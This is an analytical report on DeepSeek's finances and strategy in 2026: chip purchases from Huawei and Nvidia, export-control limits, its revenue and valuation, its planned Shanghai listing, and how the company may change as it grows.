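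Dongcha Beating also repeats Liang's rule that four Huawei chips can do the work of one Nvidia chip, but doesn't say which Nvidia chip. In the transcript, Liang says he means the GB300. The ratio is unlikely to be one of the transcription errors Huxiu warned of, because it appears three times: in the rule itself, in his figures for training an American-sized model, and when he equates 16,000 Huawei chips with 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. A GB300 combines B300 chips with a general-purpose processor, but Liang seems to be counting single B300s. By his ratio, 160,000 950DTs can do the work of about 40,000 B300s.

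The ratio depends on the task. According to Epoch AI's figures, a B300 can do 6.75 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's 950DT, but can move data to and from memory only twice as fast. Generating a reply involves spending much of the time fetching data from memory, so the 950DT does relatively well at that task. For work limited by calculation, 160,000 950DTs would equal only about 24,000 B300s. Liang's figure of four falls between these two ratios and is a reasonable average.

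The price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300s also rose during the four months of the second round, from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, Zhidx reports, citing The Information. That is more than five times what such a server costs in most other countries.

The table shows how much computing power DeepSeek could get for 40 billion yuan:

| What DeepSeek buys | Price | Computing power, in B300s |
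|---|---|---|
| 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | 250,000 yuan each | 40,000, at Liang's ratio |
| Nvidia servers in China, start of the second round | 15 million yuan for eight chips | 21,300 |
| Nvidia servers in China, end of the second round | 19 million yuan for eight chips | 16,800 |
| Nvidia servers at foreign prices | under 3.8 million yuan for eight chips | more than 84,000 |

At Chinese prices, Huawei's chips provide more than twice as much computing power for the money as Nvidia's. This somewhat overstates Huawei's advantage, because the Nvidia prices include the rest of the server and the Huawei price appears to cover only the chip. But a company that could buy Nvidia servers abroad would get more than twice as much computing power for the money as Huawei's chips provide.

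Liang had thought the first round too small to pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones. At the autumn prices, the 50,000 Nvidia chips he thought necessary would cost about 119 billion yuan, more than the second round raised. The 200,000 Huawei chips would cost 50 billion. After the second round, DeepSeek could afford the Huawei chips if Huawei could deliver them, but perhaps not the servers, buildings and experiments as well.

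The Information reports that DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partly because Nvidia's chips had become more expensive. But server prices rose by only 27 per cent, which would have raised a budget of 50 billion yuan to about 63 billion, so DeepSeek must also have wanted more chips, a larger reserve, or both.

### Limits that money does not remove

US export controls restrict DeepSeek in three ways. The most direct is the restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which The Information still described as in force at the end of October 2026. The price of a B300 server also suggests that the restriction is in force, since buyers would hardly pay five times the foreign price if they could order the servers freely.

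The US also restricts what Huawei needs to make its own chips. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's manufacturer to fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area until at least 2030. Huawei can partly make up for this by making larger chips and connecting more of them, but both cost more and use more electricity.

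The tightest limit in 2026 is memory. An AI chip has to fetch a model's parameters repeatedly, so designers place *high-bandwidth memory* beside the processor. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips, which is difficult, and South Korean companies have long supplied much of it. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before US controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT, which is one of DeepSeek's backers.

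Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About half are 950PRs, a version of the 950 with slower memory that is easier to get, and most of the rest are an older model. Only about 320,000 are 950DTs, including 80,000 with smuggled memory. DeepSeek's reported order equals half of all the 950DTs, and Huawei has much bigger customers to supply. Liang said the large internet companies were getting more than 100,000 chips each.

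The 16,000 chips that Huawei had allocated to DeepSeek would cost about 4 billion yuan at September prices, less than 3 per cent of what the company raised. Liang said they would be enough to train DeepSeek's current generation of models but not the next one. He was buying them mainly to help Huawei improve its software.

DeepSeek needs ten times its first allocation to reach 160,000. That looks possible by 2028, but probably not much sooner. Epoch, using estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects CXMT to increase its production capacity for high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will want some of that memory. Liang also expected production to hold Chinese companies back through 2028, but he was more optimistic about later years.

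DeepSeek is still looking for more Nvidia chips, Dongcha Beating reports. A remark in the transcript may explain how it gets them. Liang seems to tell investors that the big internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can buy some "non-compliant" chips. He does not say whether he means American or Chinese rules, or where the chips come from. A single word in an unconfirmed, machine-made transcript is weak evidence that DeepSeek broke any law, but it does fit the prices, which are what one would expect if Nvidia's newest chips reached China only through middlemen.

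### Running models on Huawei's chips

Programmers usually write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools the company has developed for almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much younger, and buyers of Huawei's chips struggled for years to use them well.

DeepSeek gets round this with TileLang, a programming language that lets engineers describe a calculation in general terms, which a compiler then translates for a particular chip. Liang told investors that this slows a chip by only 1 to 2 per cent, a figure also given in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He predicted that within a year the industry would stop regarding Huawei's software as a problem.

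On 30 September, DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in TileLang and five other components of its software. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes this as part of a trade. Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove what its chips can do, and DeepSeek, which has leading models, cannot buy enough chips.

DeepInfer followed on 20 October. It runs on Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). It also supports speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. DeepSeek said it wanted to help others reduce the cost and energy use of running models, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer* (2026).

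On 1 December DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve customers on Ascend chips, Yicai reports. It also published measurements from 950DT machines handling real requests to V4.1 Flash. According to the company's statement, reposted by JRJ, the average request contained 98,000 tokens, the length of a book. Half of all replies began within 277 milliseconds, and the model then generated 138 tokens a second.

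These impressive speeds depend heavily on reusing earlier work. An agent sends the model much the same text at every step, so DeepSeek stores the results of processing it. On this service, results for 97.2 per cent of the input were already stored, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). If that share is measured in tokens, the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Zhong Xinlong, of the CCID research institute, told the newspaper that DeepSeek had not published all of the storage system or all of the software that divides requests among machines. Other companies may therefore find it hard to match these speeds with the published code.

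DeepSeek also disclosed that each chip brought in 118 yuan an hour at its off-peak prices. A 950DT that cost 250,000 yuan would earn that back in about 2,100 hours, or 88 days, if it were always this busy. That is much shorter than the ten months Liang called reasonable in May, and within the two to four months implied by the August price increase. The rest of the server, the electricity and any idle time would make the real payback period longer.

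At that rate, about 6,500 busy chips could have generated all of DeepSeek's revenue in September, which was about 6.7 billion yuan annualised. DeepSeek also needs chips for its free chatbot and for the growth it expects, but 160,000 would still be a very large number to use only for answering requests. Either DeepSeek expects many times more use by 2028, or it will want to train models on some of the chips.

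### Training is harder

A finished model's parameters no longer change, so engineers can tune the software closely to one model and one kind of chip. A fairly small group of chips can answer a request on its own, and if one of those chips fails, another group can take over.

In training, thousands of chips work on the same model at once. They have to combine their results and update the parameters after each step before starting the next, so one slow chip or connection can delay all the others, and a single fault can stop the run. The more chips there are, the more time they spend waiting for data from one another. Small calculation errors can also build up over weeks and spoil the model.

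Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips.

In June 2026, a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained DeepSeek's largest model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,000 older Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the news to the Shenzhen government. Pre-training, which comes before post-training, usually takes many more chips. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training at the time, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

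Zhong points out that using Huawei's chips only for inference would still free some of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training. But training already took more than 70 per cent of DeepSeek's computing power in September, so moving everything else to Huawei's chips would increase the computing power available for training by at most 43 per cent (100 ÷ 70). If DeepSeek wants to train a much larger model and cannot buy many more Nvidia chips, it has to train on Huawei's.

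### The plan for V5

Reports of DeepSeek's training plans changed quickly in the autumn. In September, Bloomberg's sources said the company had no plans to train models on the 950DT. By late October, Dongcha Beating had heard that pre-training on the chip could start at the end of the year. On 3 November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek would train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) carried the story in English. Levi Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the 950 would be the main training chip, with 2027 the likely year.

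The reports do not necessarily conflict. Bloomberg's sources were describing the chips for Ulanqab, and DeepSeek would have to use another site to train V5 before that one opens. The plan also fits Liang's statement in May that Huawei could not supply enough chips for a much larger model in 2026 but might in 2027 or 2028.

How many chips V5 needs depends on its size, which DeepSeek has not announced. Liang said the next step up would be a model with about 150 billion active parameters. If the number of chips rises in proportion to active parameters, his figure of 200,000 for an 800-billion model implies:

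200,000 × (150 ÷ 800) = 37,500 chips

The rule is crude, but it agrees with his other estimate. It gives 16,000 chips for a model with 64 billion active parameters, and he said 16,000 were enough for the current generation, which has around 50 billion. DeepSeek would then need more than twice its first allocation to train V5, but less than a quarter of the 160,000. That is much more realistic for 2027.

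Huawei seems willing to help. Dongcha Beating reports that its engineers have been based in DeepSeek's offices for some time and are incorporating what DeepSeek learns from training into the design of the next chips. Huawei also plans to reserve for DeepSeek most of the first batch of its next chip, the 960DT, which is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Huawei's roadmap, the chip will have roughly twice the performance of the 950. Epoch lists the large systems built around the 960 for the end of 2027, so the first batch may be small.

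Huawei's engineers were also there for the failed R2 run, so their presence does not guarantee success. But the software has since improved, and DeepSeek now has experience running a busy service on the 950DT.

Experts disagree about how much work Huawei's software still needs. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, call the software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch thinks Huawei's CANN is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and notes that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia when they can. The December measurements support Shan and Patel on inference. For training, Epoch's caution is better founded until DeepSeek completes a large pre-training run on Huawei's chips.

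## Can DeepSeek's revenue support its growth and a stock-market listing?

DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan ($71 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to accounts that leaked in August. A month later, Liang told investors that annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had reached $1 billion. That is about 560 million yuan a month, so DeepSeek was apparently earning more in one month than it had in the first seven months of the year combined.

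### The leaked accounts

*DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, published by The Information, cites two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances as its source for the accounts. The revenue was roughly ten times that of all 2025, so 2025 revenue was about 48 million yuan.

DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan over the seven months, after losing 935 million in 2025. Its average monthly loss rose from 78 million yuan to 102 million. Zhang, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍*, describes the loss as narrowing, but that description compares a seven-month total with a twelve-month one.

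The accounts also include gross margins. A gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a service, which for DeepSeek are mainly the costs of running its models. The margin was 82.9 per cent on API sales but only 44.6 per cent for the whole company. Since nearly all the revenue comes from the API, the free chatbot probably accounts for most of the difference:

Direct costs of the API: 17.1% × 475 million = 81 million yuan

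Direct costs of the whole company: 55.4% × 475 million = 263 million yuan

On these figures, the chatbot cost up to 182 million yuan, more than twice as much as the API. That is only about 0.2 yuan per month for each of the 129 million monthly users QuestMobile counted in June.

Zhang compares DeepSeek's API margin with OpenAI's 39 per cent margin in the first quarter and the 63 per cent expected at Anthropic for 2026. DeepSeek's overall margin is the fairer comparison, because the other two figures cover whole companies. That margin is slightly above OpenAI's and well below Anthropic's.

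According to the leak, DeepSeek spent roughly 11 billion yuan on renting servers and buying chips and other computing equipment, up from 1.2 billion in 2025. Ifeng Tech's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against subtracting this spending from revenue to find the loss. Companies spread the cost of chips over the years they expect to use them. Revenue plus the loss comes to 1.19 billion yuan, so unless DeepSeek had a lot of other income, at least 9.8 billion of the 11 billion had not yet appeared in its profit and loss account and will lower its results for years.

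### How revenue could jump so fast

The January-to-July average of 68 million yuan a month understates what DeepSeek was earning by the end of that period. On 15 July The Information reported annualised revenue of $400 million to $500 million, according to Zhidx's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). That is about 220 million to 280 million yuan a month.

The lower figure fits the accounts if revenue nearly doubled every month, from about 5 million yuan in January, close to the 2025 monthly average of 4 million, to 224 million in July. The total for those seven months would be about 470 million. But this works only if the annualised figure reflects revenue in early July. If DeepSeek had already earned 224 million yuan in June and at least as much in July, it would have earned almost nothing from January to May. The July figure was therefore probably extrapolated from a few good days or weeks.

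From July to September, monthly revenue had to grow by another 2 to 2.5 times. The price increase of 17 August could explain all of this. It introduced a peak rate and an off-peak rate at half the price. Zhidx gives the new prices for V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, along with the percentage increases, from which it is possible to work out the old prices:

| V4-Flash, yuan per million tokens | Old price | New off-peak price | New peak price |
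|---|---|---|---|
| Input that DeepSeek has already processed and stored | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |

The increase of 2.3 to 4.5 times that Liang mentioned to investors matches the change in output prices, from off-peak to peak. A customer's overall increase depends on the mix of stored input, new input and output. For example, if an agent sends 1 million tokens of input, 96 per cent of it already stored, and receives 10,000 tokens of output, the job used to cost 0.079 yuan. It now costs 0.153 yuan off-peak or 0.306 yuan at peak times, which is 1.9 or 3.9 times as much.

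If customers had kept using the API exactly as they did in July, revenue would have risen to between about 430 million and 1.1 billion yuan a month. The reported 560 million is near the bottom of that range, so total use may have stayed flat or fallen. Liang said that no customers had left, but they may have sent fewer requests, moved work to off-peak hours or switched to a cheaper model.

### Can the $1 billion figure be trusted?

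Liang gave investors the $1 billion figure while raising money from them. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes it to two people with direct knowledge. Nobody has published audited accounts, and it is unclear which period's revenue DeepSeek annualized. A full month's revenue would be fairly solid evidence, much stronger than revenue from a good week just after the price increase.

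DeepSeek's technical figures allow a rough check. In October the company said that one cluster running V4.1 Flash handled 155 trillion tokens a day, with 96 per cent of input already stored, Kong reports. At V4-Flash's off-peak prices, and treating all the tokens as input, a day's work would bring in:

155 million × (0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 1.5) = about 17 million yuan

That is about 500 million yuan a month. The true figure could be lower if V4.1 Flash costs less than V4-Flash or if the cluster also serves the free chatbot. It could be higher because output costs more than input and some customers pay peak prices. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own numbers, though not the ones Liang gave investors. It suggests that monthly revenue of 560 million yuan is plausible.

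### What customers are buying

DeepSeek's main attraction is its low price. Zhang reports that even at peak times after the price increase, DeepSeek charged $3.96 for 1 million tokens of output from its larger model, V4-Pro. Moonshot charged $15 for the same amount from Kimi K3, and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 5.

DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models are especially popular with developers. According to Dongcha Beating, the version of V4.1 Flash released on 17 October scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, slightly ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic had released ten days earlier.

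DeepSeek released its coding agent, DeepSeek Harness, on 13 August. Baijing Lab reports that some developers thought it too similar to Pi, an existing coding agent, while others saw great potential. DeepSeek earns money from Harness only when people use it with the paid API. Harness may also help DeepSeek improve its models. An entrepreneur told Baijing Lab that records of real tasks, including test results and users' corrections, could become an important source of training data.

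Since 1 November DeepSeek has also charged developers 5 yuan per thousand requests to search the web or fetch a page. This will add little to revenue soon, because DeepSeek would need about 1.1 billion such requests a month to add 1 per cent to September's figure.

Reliability may matter more. Kong reports that DeepSeek had two large outages in 2026 that each took hours to repair. A business that runs its agents on the API all day may be willing to pay more for a service without such outages.

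### What the OpenRouter ranking measures

By late October, DeepSeek's models had led OpenRouter's weekly ranking for three weeks, according to Ifeng Tech's report on the company's hiring. OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens that pass through its service. Since its customers can easily switch models, the ranking is useful evidence that developers still wanted DeepSeek's models two months after the price increase.

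The table is much weaker evidence about revenue. It leaves out everyone who buys directly from DeepSeek, uses the chatbot or runs a published model on their own machines. It also counts requests that other companies answer with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and DeepSeek earns nothing from those requests. If the August increase drove customers to those companies, DeepSeek could have lost income while keeping its place in the table.

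Counting tokens also favours cheap models. Anthropic earns as much from one token of Opus 5 output as DeepSeek does from about 37 tokens of V4-Flash output at off-peak prices. Agents inflate the count further by sending the same input repeatedly, and DeepSeek charges very little for text it has already stored.

### Would $1 billion a year cover the costs?

In the leaked transcript of the May meeting, Liang says that annualised revenue of $1 billion would cover DeepSeek's costs. The accounts for January to July allow a rough check. They show a gross profit of 212 million yuan and a loss of 715 million, so DeepSeek spent about 930 million, or 1.6 billion a year, on research, staff and everything else apart from running its services.

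The table below starts with the gross profit that September's revenue would produce at the old API margin, after paying for the free chatbot. It then subtracts other costs one at a time.

| Item | Billion yuan a year | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on revenue of 6.7 billion | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Research, staff and other costs at the January–July rate | −1.6 | 3.6 |
| 500 new employees at 2 million yuan each | −1.0 | 2.6 |
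| 11 billion of computing equipment, written off over five years | −2.2 | 0.4 |
| 160,000 Huawei chips for 40 billion, written off over three years | −13.3 | −12.9 |

The number of new employees and their cost are assumptions. The fourth row is probably too high, because part of the 11 billion went on rent and some is already counted in the earlier rows. The higher prices should have raised the API margin, which could add about half a billion yuan to the first row.

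Liang's statement was therefore right for DeepSeek as it was in May, and it probably still holds after the hiring. It will no longer hold once DeepSeek installs the 160,000 chips. The company would then need about 22 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) in annual revenue to break even at the old API margin, more than three times September's level. It has some time to reach that revenue, since the data centre is not due to open before late 2027.

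Employees' options could produce a loss much sooner. Accounting rules treat options as a staff cost even though the company pays no cash. Dongcha Beating calculated that the whole option pool was worth 17.5 billion yuan at the first-round price. At the lower valuation that the two companies' disclosures imply, it was worth about 15 billion. If DeepSeek granted the whole pool at an exercise price close to zero and spread the cost over four years, it would record an expense of about 4.4 billion yuan a year, or 3.8 billion at the lower valuation. Either amount would turn the 3.6 billion yuan surplus in the second row into a loss.

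DeepSeek raised 156.5 billion yuan in its two funding rounds, so none of this threatens its survival. But it already invests far more than it earns. From January to July it spent about 1.6 billion yuan a month on computing, almost three times its revenue in September.

### Ninety-two times revenue

Investors in the second round paid about 92 times annualised revenue (615.5 ÷ 6.7) at the valuation of 615.5 billion yuan reported in the press, or 90 times at the 605.5 billion implied by the company register.

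DeepSeek's nearest listed competitors have similar revenues. Zhipu reported annualised revenue of $1.8 billion, according to Zhang, and MiniMax reported $800 million for August, up from $150 million in February. According to TMTPost's *烧钱与营收并进，DeepSeek被曝前七个月收入4.75亿元*, MiniMax published its figure overnight after DeepSeek's accounts leaked. The timing suggests that these companies use annualised revenue partly as advertising.

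Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January at HK$116.20 a share. When the shares peaked at HK$2,980 in June, the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion, according to JRJ's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). By 20 October the shares had fallen to HK$484.80. If the number of shares had not changed since the peak, Zhipu was then worth at least HK$163 billion.

Anthropic, a useful comparison from outside China, was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. Its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Zhidx.

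| Company and date | Value | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, second round | $92 billion | $1 billion | 92 |
| Zhipu, June peak | over $128 billion | $1.8 billion | over 71 |
| Zhipu, 20 October | at least $21 billion | $1.8 billion | at least 12 |
| Anthropic, 19 November | $1,750 billion | over $65 billion | under 27 |

The table's revenue and valuation dates do not match exactly. Zhipu's revenue was probably lower in June than when it announced the $1.8 billion, so its peak multiple was higher than the table suggests. Anthropic's revenue had probably grown by November, so its multiple was lower. Still, DeepSeek's investors paid a multiple much closer to Zhipu's at its peak than to Zhipu's in October. At 12 times revenue, DeepSeek would be worth about 80 billion yuan, just over half of what it has raised.

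Some investors accept that DeepSeek's revenue cannot justify its price. They argue that the value of such a company depends more on its future models and its chance of reaching AGI than on its current cash flow, according to Ifeng Tech's account of a report by the magazine Caijing. DeepSeek did not try to maximise its revenue in 2026, since it used most of its chips to train new models. That is a reason to expect faster revenue growth later, though it is hard to express as a valuation multiple.

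Shanghai's investors might pay more than Hong Kong's. *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (Tencent Technology, 2026) cites a market insider's estimate that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 trillion to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, or 224 to 373 times September's annualised revenue. The article does not explain the estimate. The memory-chip maker CXMT reached a market value of 3.28 trillion yuan on its first day in Shanghai, but a chipmaker's valuation is a weak guide to what investors will pay for a language-model company.

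### The listing plan

Bloomberg reported in July that DeepSeek was talking to accountants and investment banks. According to JRJ's *DeepSeek被曝最快年底递交A股上市申请* (2026), the company wanted its accounts ready by the end of December. It would then apply to list at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and begin trading in 2027, though Bloomberg's sources said the timetable could change.

DeepSeek chose the STAR Market at a convenient time. On 17 June, Wu Qing, the chairman of China's securities regulator, announced that the market would open its fifth listing standard to AI companies, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *消息人士：DeepSeek已启动科创板上市筹备 正大量招人* (2026). This standard lets companies list before they make a profit. DeepSeek may not need it if it uses its 2026 accounts, because another STAR Market standard requires only 300 million yuan of revenue in the latest year for a company of its size.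 DeepSeek's revenue was far below that in 2025 but had passed it by July 2026.

Reuters reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). The word "hired" may have been premature, because CITIC was examining the company but had not signed a formal agreement to coach it for the listing, according to JRJ's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026). National Business Daily later confirmed through its own source that CITIC was preparing the listing, Guo reports.

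CITIC is also an investor. It holds 7.65 per cent of the second-round partnership, or about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. This is the largest stake among at least nine brokerages listed in Eastmoney's *9家券商入局DeepSeek，中信证券成行业最大"赢家"* (2026). CITIC would therefore profit from a high share price while helping to check the accounts that the price depends on.

Yan Wentao, the finance chief, is in charge of preparations for the listing. He was previously a partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse and had invested in ByteDance and in two of DeepSeek's listed competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax. Liang wants to list partly so that he can use the proceeds to offer key staff better incentives, according to a source cited by JRJ.

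The accounts may disappoint anyone who expects to see $1 billion. An investment banker told 21st Century Business Herald that DeepSeek might prefer to base its prospectus on full annual results rather than annualised revenue. If DeepSeek earned 400 million yuan in August and 560 million in each later month, its 2026 revenue would be:

475 + 400 + 4 × 560 = about 3,100 million yuan

The second-round valuation is about 200 times that.

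### Has DeepSeek applied?

No public evidence shows that DeepSeek has begun the formal process of listing. Before a Chinese company applies to list, a securities firm must coach its managers on the duties of a listed company and register the coaching with the regulator's local office. The coaching normally lasts at least three months, according to China Newsweek's *不差钱的DeepSeek，冲刺上市？* (2026). For DeepSeek to apply in 2026, the securities firm would therefore have had to register the coaching by the end of September.

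21st Century Business Herald found no registration on the website of the regulator's Zhejiang office on 10 September. Ten weeks later, Liu Xiaojie still described the listing as a plan and mentioned no registration. Journalists were watching closely and would probably have noticed one. If DeepSeek registered in early December, it could normally apply in March 2027 at the earliest. An application in 2026 now looks unlikely, though trading in 2027 would still be possible.

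### When can the investors sell?

Under rules from China's securities regulator, anyone who becomes a shareholder in the 12 months before a company applies to list must hold the shares for 36 months after acquiring them. This makes it harder to buy cheaply just before a listing and sell to the public soon afterwards.

If DeepSeek applied in March 2027, both of its funding rounds would fall within the preceding 12 months. The second-round partnership entered the register on 17 November 2026, so its shares would stay locked until about November 2029. First-round investors would be locked in until about mid-2029 if the listing ends their separate five-year lock-up, or until 2031 if it does not, as Dongcha Beating assumes. Tencent Technology reported in September that DeepSeek expected to set a three-year lock-up for the second round to match the listing rules.

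Delaying the application would help the second-round investors very little. DeepSeek would have to wait until November 2027 to avoid the 36-month rule, and it would probably not begin trading until 2028. Chinese company law bars pre-listing shareholders from selling in the first year after a listing, so these investors would still have to wait until 2029 to sell.

TMTPost links the sharp fall in the market values of Zhipu and MiniMax to the end, in the summer, of restrictions on share sales by their pre-listing investors. DeepSeek's longer lock-up should protect its share price from similar selling for about the first two years. But in the second half of 2029, outside investors could become free to sell about a quarter of the company within a few months, a stake worth about 150 billion yuan at the second-round price.

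## Will a larger DeepSeek still do research as it did when small?

Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's employees have no performance targets, seldom work overtime and choose how to spend about half of their time. The company had perhaps 300 people then. If the fast expansion that Dong reported in October continues, it could soon have twice as many.

Most of what is known about these habits comes from Liang himself. The transcript of his remarks shows that he was talking to investors, so he had a reason to make the company sound special. Royle (2026), in *Despite China's 996 culture*, instead presents the remarks as part of a discussion with staff. A person close to DeepSeek independently told Jiang that the company was very flat, which supports the general picture but not the details about targets or free time.

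### How the small company worked

In the leaked transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek assigns work from the top only when many people have to cooperate, for instance to release V4. He calls this "proper work" and tries to keep it below half of each person's time. In the rest of their time, people explore whatever they think is important. They need little coordination unless an idea takes a lot of computing power.

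Free time lets people test ideas that no manager would have thought to assign. TMTPost's *500亿融资刚到账，梁文锋就要干掉DeepSeek的“杀手锏”* (2026) gives the example of multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses a model's working record of the text it has processed. MLA began as a young researcher's own idea, and once it looked promising, DeepSeek quickly provided the resources to make it work. This is only one success, and Liang gave no figures for how many such ideas fail.

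More researchers would also need more chips. If DeepSeek doubled its research staff but not its computing power, each researcher could run only half as many experiments. DeepSeek is buying chips, so this may not happen. If it did, free time would be much less useful to researchers who had to wait weeks for a machine.

The lack of targets should help people take risks. A researcher who has to show results every quarter will tend to choose a project that is sure to produce them. Liang relies instead on a shared vision, which is unwritten and which he admits employees may understand differently. A few newcomers can pick it up from colleagues, but if the company doubles within a year, half the staff will be new and will learn it largely from one another. Managers will also know less about each person's work, so when someone has no results, they will find it harder to tell whether the research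 is slow or isn't being done.

Liang attributed the lack of overtime to two things: people under pressure don't think about problems of their own choosing, and DeepSeek does so few things that there isn't much work to share out. He admitted that many of its products were unfinished because nobody had filled the gaps. The first reason applies to a company of any size, but the second was already becoming less true, since DeepSeek was building a coding agent and planning a data centre. In June, Cui described the new Harness team's workload as heavy.

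Jiang's source also said that more than a hundred people could share one technical document, in which everyone could see who was doing what. This helps researchers avoid repeating each other's work and pick up useful results quickly. But if each person added 100 words a day, 150 people would write 15,000 words, which takes about an hour to read. With 600 people, it would take four hours. Most employees would then read only the parts closest to their own work, and the company would have something like departments even if nobody had created them.

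### Why more engineers could help researchers

To run its services, DeepSeek needs people with different skills from its researchers. Zimubang reports that around the release of V4, users still often got "server busy" messages and had conversations interrupted. A free user can try again later, but a business may lose money if its agents stop working. Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Tao that DeepSeek's engineering, operations and business services had been thin. Baijing Lab adds that a few researchers could not maintain Harness, its plug-ins and a stable online service by themselves.

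Hiring engineers could also protect the time researchers have for their own ideas. Suppose 300 people spend half their time on assigned work, equal to 150 full-time jobs. If growing numbers of users, clusters and agent environments double that work, it will take up all their time. But if DeepSeek hires 150 engineers who do only assigned work, the original 300 can go back to spending half their time on their own ideas. That is about as many engineers as Cui advertised for in September. It is too optimistic to assume that the new engineers can take over any of the work. Still, the example shows why staying small would not necessarily preserve the old way of working.

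A larger staff would also make DeepSeek less vulnerable when people leave. TMTPost points out that one researcher leaving such a small team can take most of what the company knows about a subject. If two or three people understand each important system, the company can replace one of them more easily.

### The gap in post-training

Baijing Lab claims that DeepSeek neglected post-training. The neglected part was probably the data that people have to prepare, such as model answers written or graded by experts. DeepSeek was clearly good at some other parts of post-training, since R1 owed its success to a learning algorithm used there.

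Liang's remarks in May support this reading. When an investor asked whether he would put more into post-training after the first round, Liang said he would, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He said DeepSeek was behind mainly in high-quality labelled data. OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier and had more money and chips, while Chinese companies had worked on the problem for only about half a year. Labelling costs as much in China as in America, so DeepSeek began with the cheaper kinds. Liang expected Chinese companies to largely solve the problem within a year.

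Liang also said that more money would not speed this up much, because the work was already expanding as fast as it could. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data at the time. But if specialists in law or medicine took over some of the labelling, the researchers would have more time for research. They might also learn less about where a model goes wrong, since labelling shows them its mistakes. Liang said that solving AI at this stage comes down to labelling data.

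The post-training gap is a good reason to hire subject experts, but less of a reason to double every department.

### Hierarchy in some departments

Liang intends to manage a larger DeepSeek by giving some departments a strict hierarchy and keeping others loose and flat. He did not say which would stay flat. Huxiu wrote in its summary that research would, which is a reasonable guess given that Liang said researchers need a relaxed environment.

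One investor asked whether DeepSeek could learn from an organisation such as Bell Labs, the AT&T research laboratory where the transistor was invented. Liang said he had no model to copy. He thought Bell Labs did not need to make money, whereas DeepSeek must eventually support itself.

His plan could go wrong when work involves both kinds of department. A researcher may be free to pursue an idea but need a cluster engineer to test it, and in a strict hierarchy the engineer's manager decides whether the engineer can help. Researchers would then be free to pursue only the ideas they could test alone. Better tools would reduce this problem, and some of the engineers DeepSeek sought in September were to build them.

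### The risks of growing

Five weeks before DeepSeek announced that it would at least double in size, Liang told investors that its size was a "sweet spot". He was explaining why other companies would struggle to run its models as cheaply. He said a smaller start-up would not have enough people to do the necessary work, and a big company would find it hard to organise them.

Fast hiring could also bring in people with different motives. Unlike the first few dozen employees, new recruits are joining a company that is preparing to go public and gives staff valuable options. Some will care as much about AGI as the early employees did, but interviewers may find it hard to identify them.

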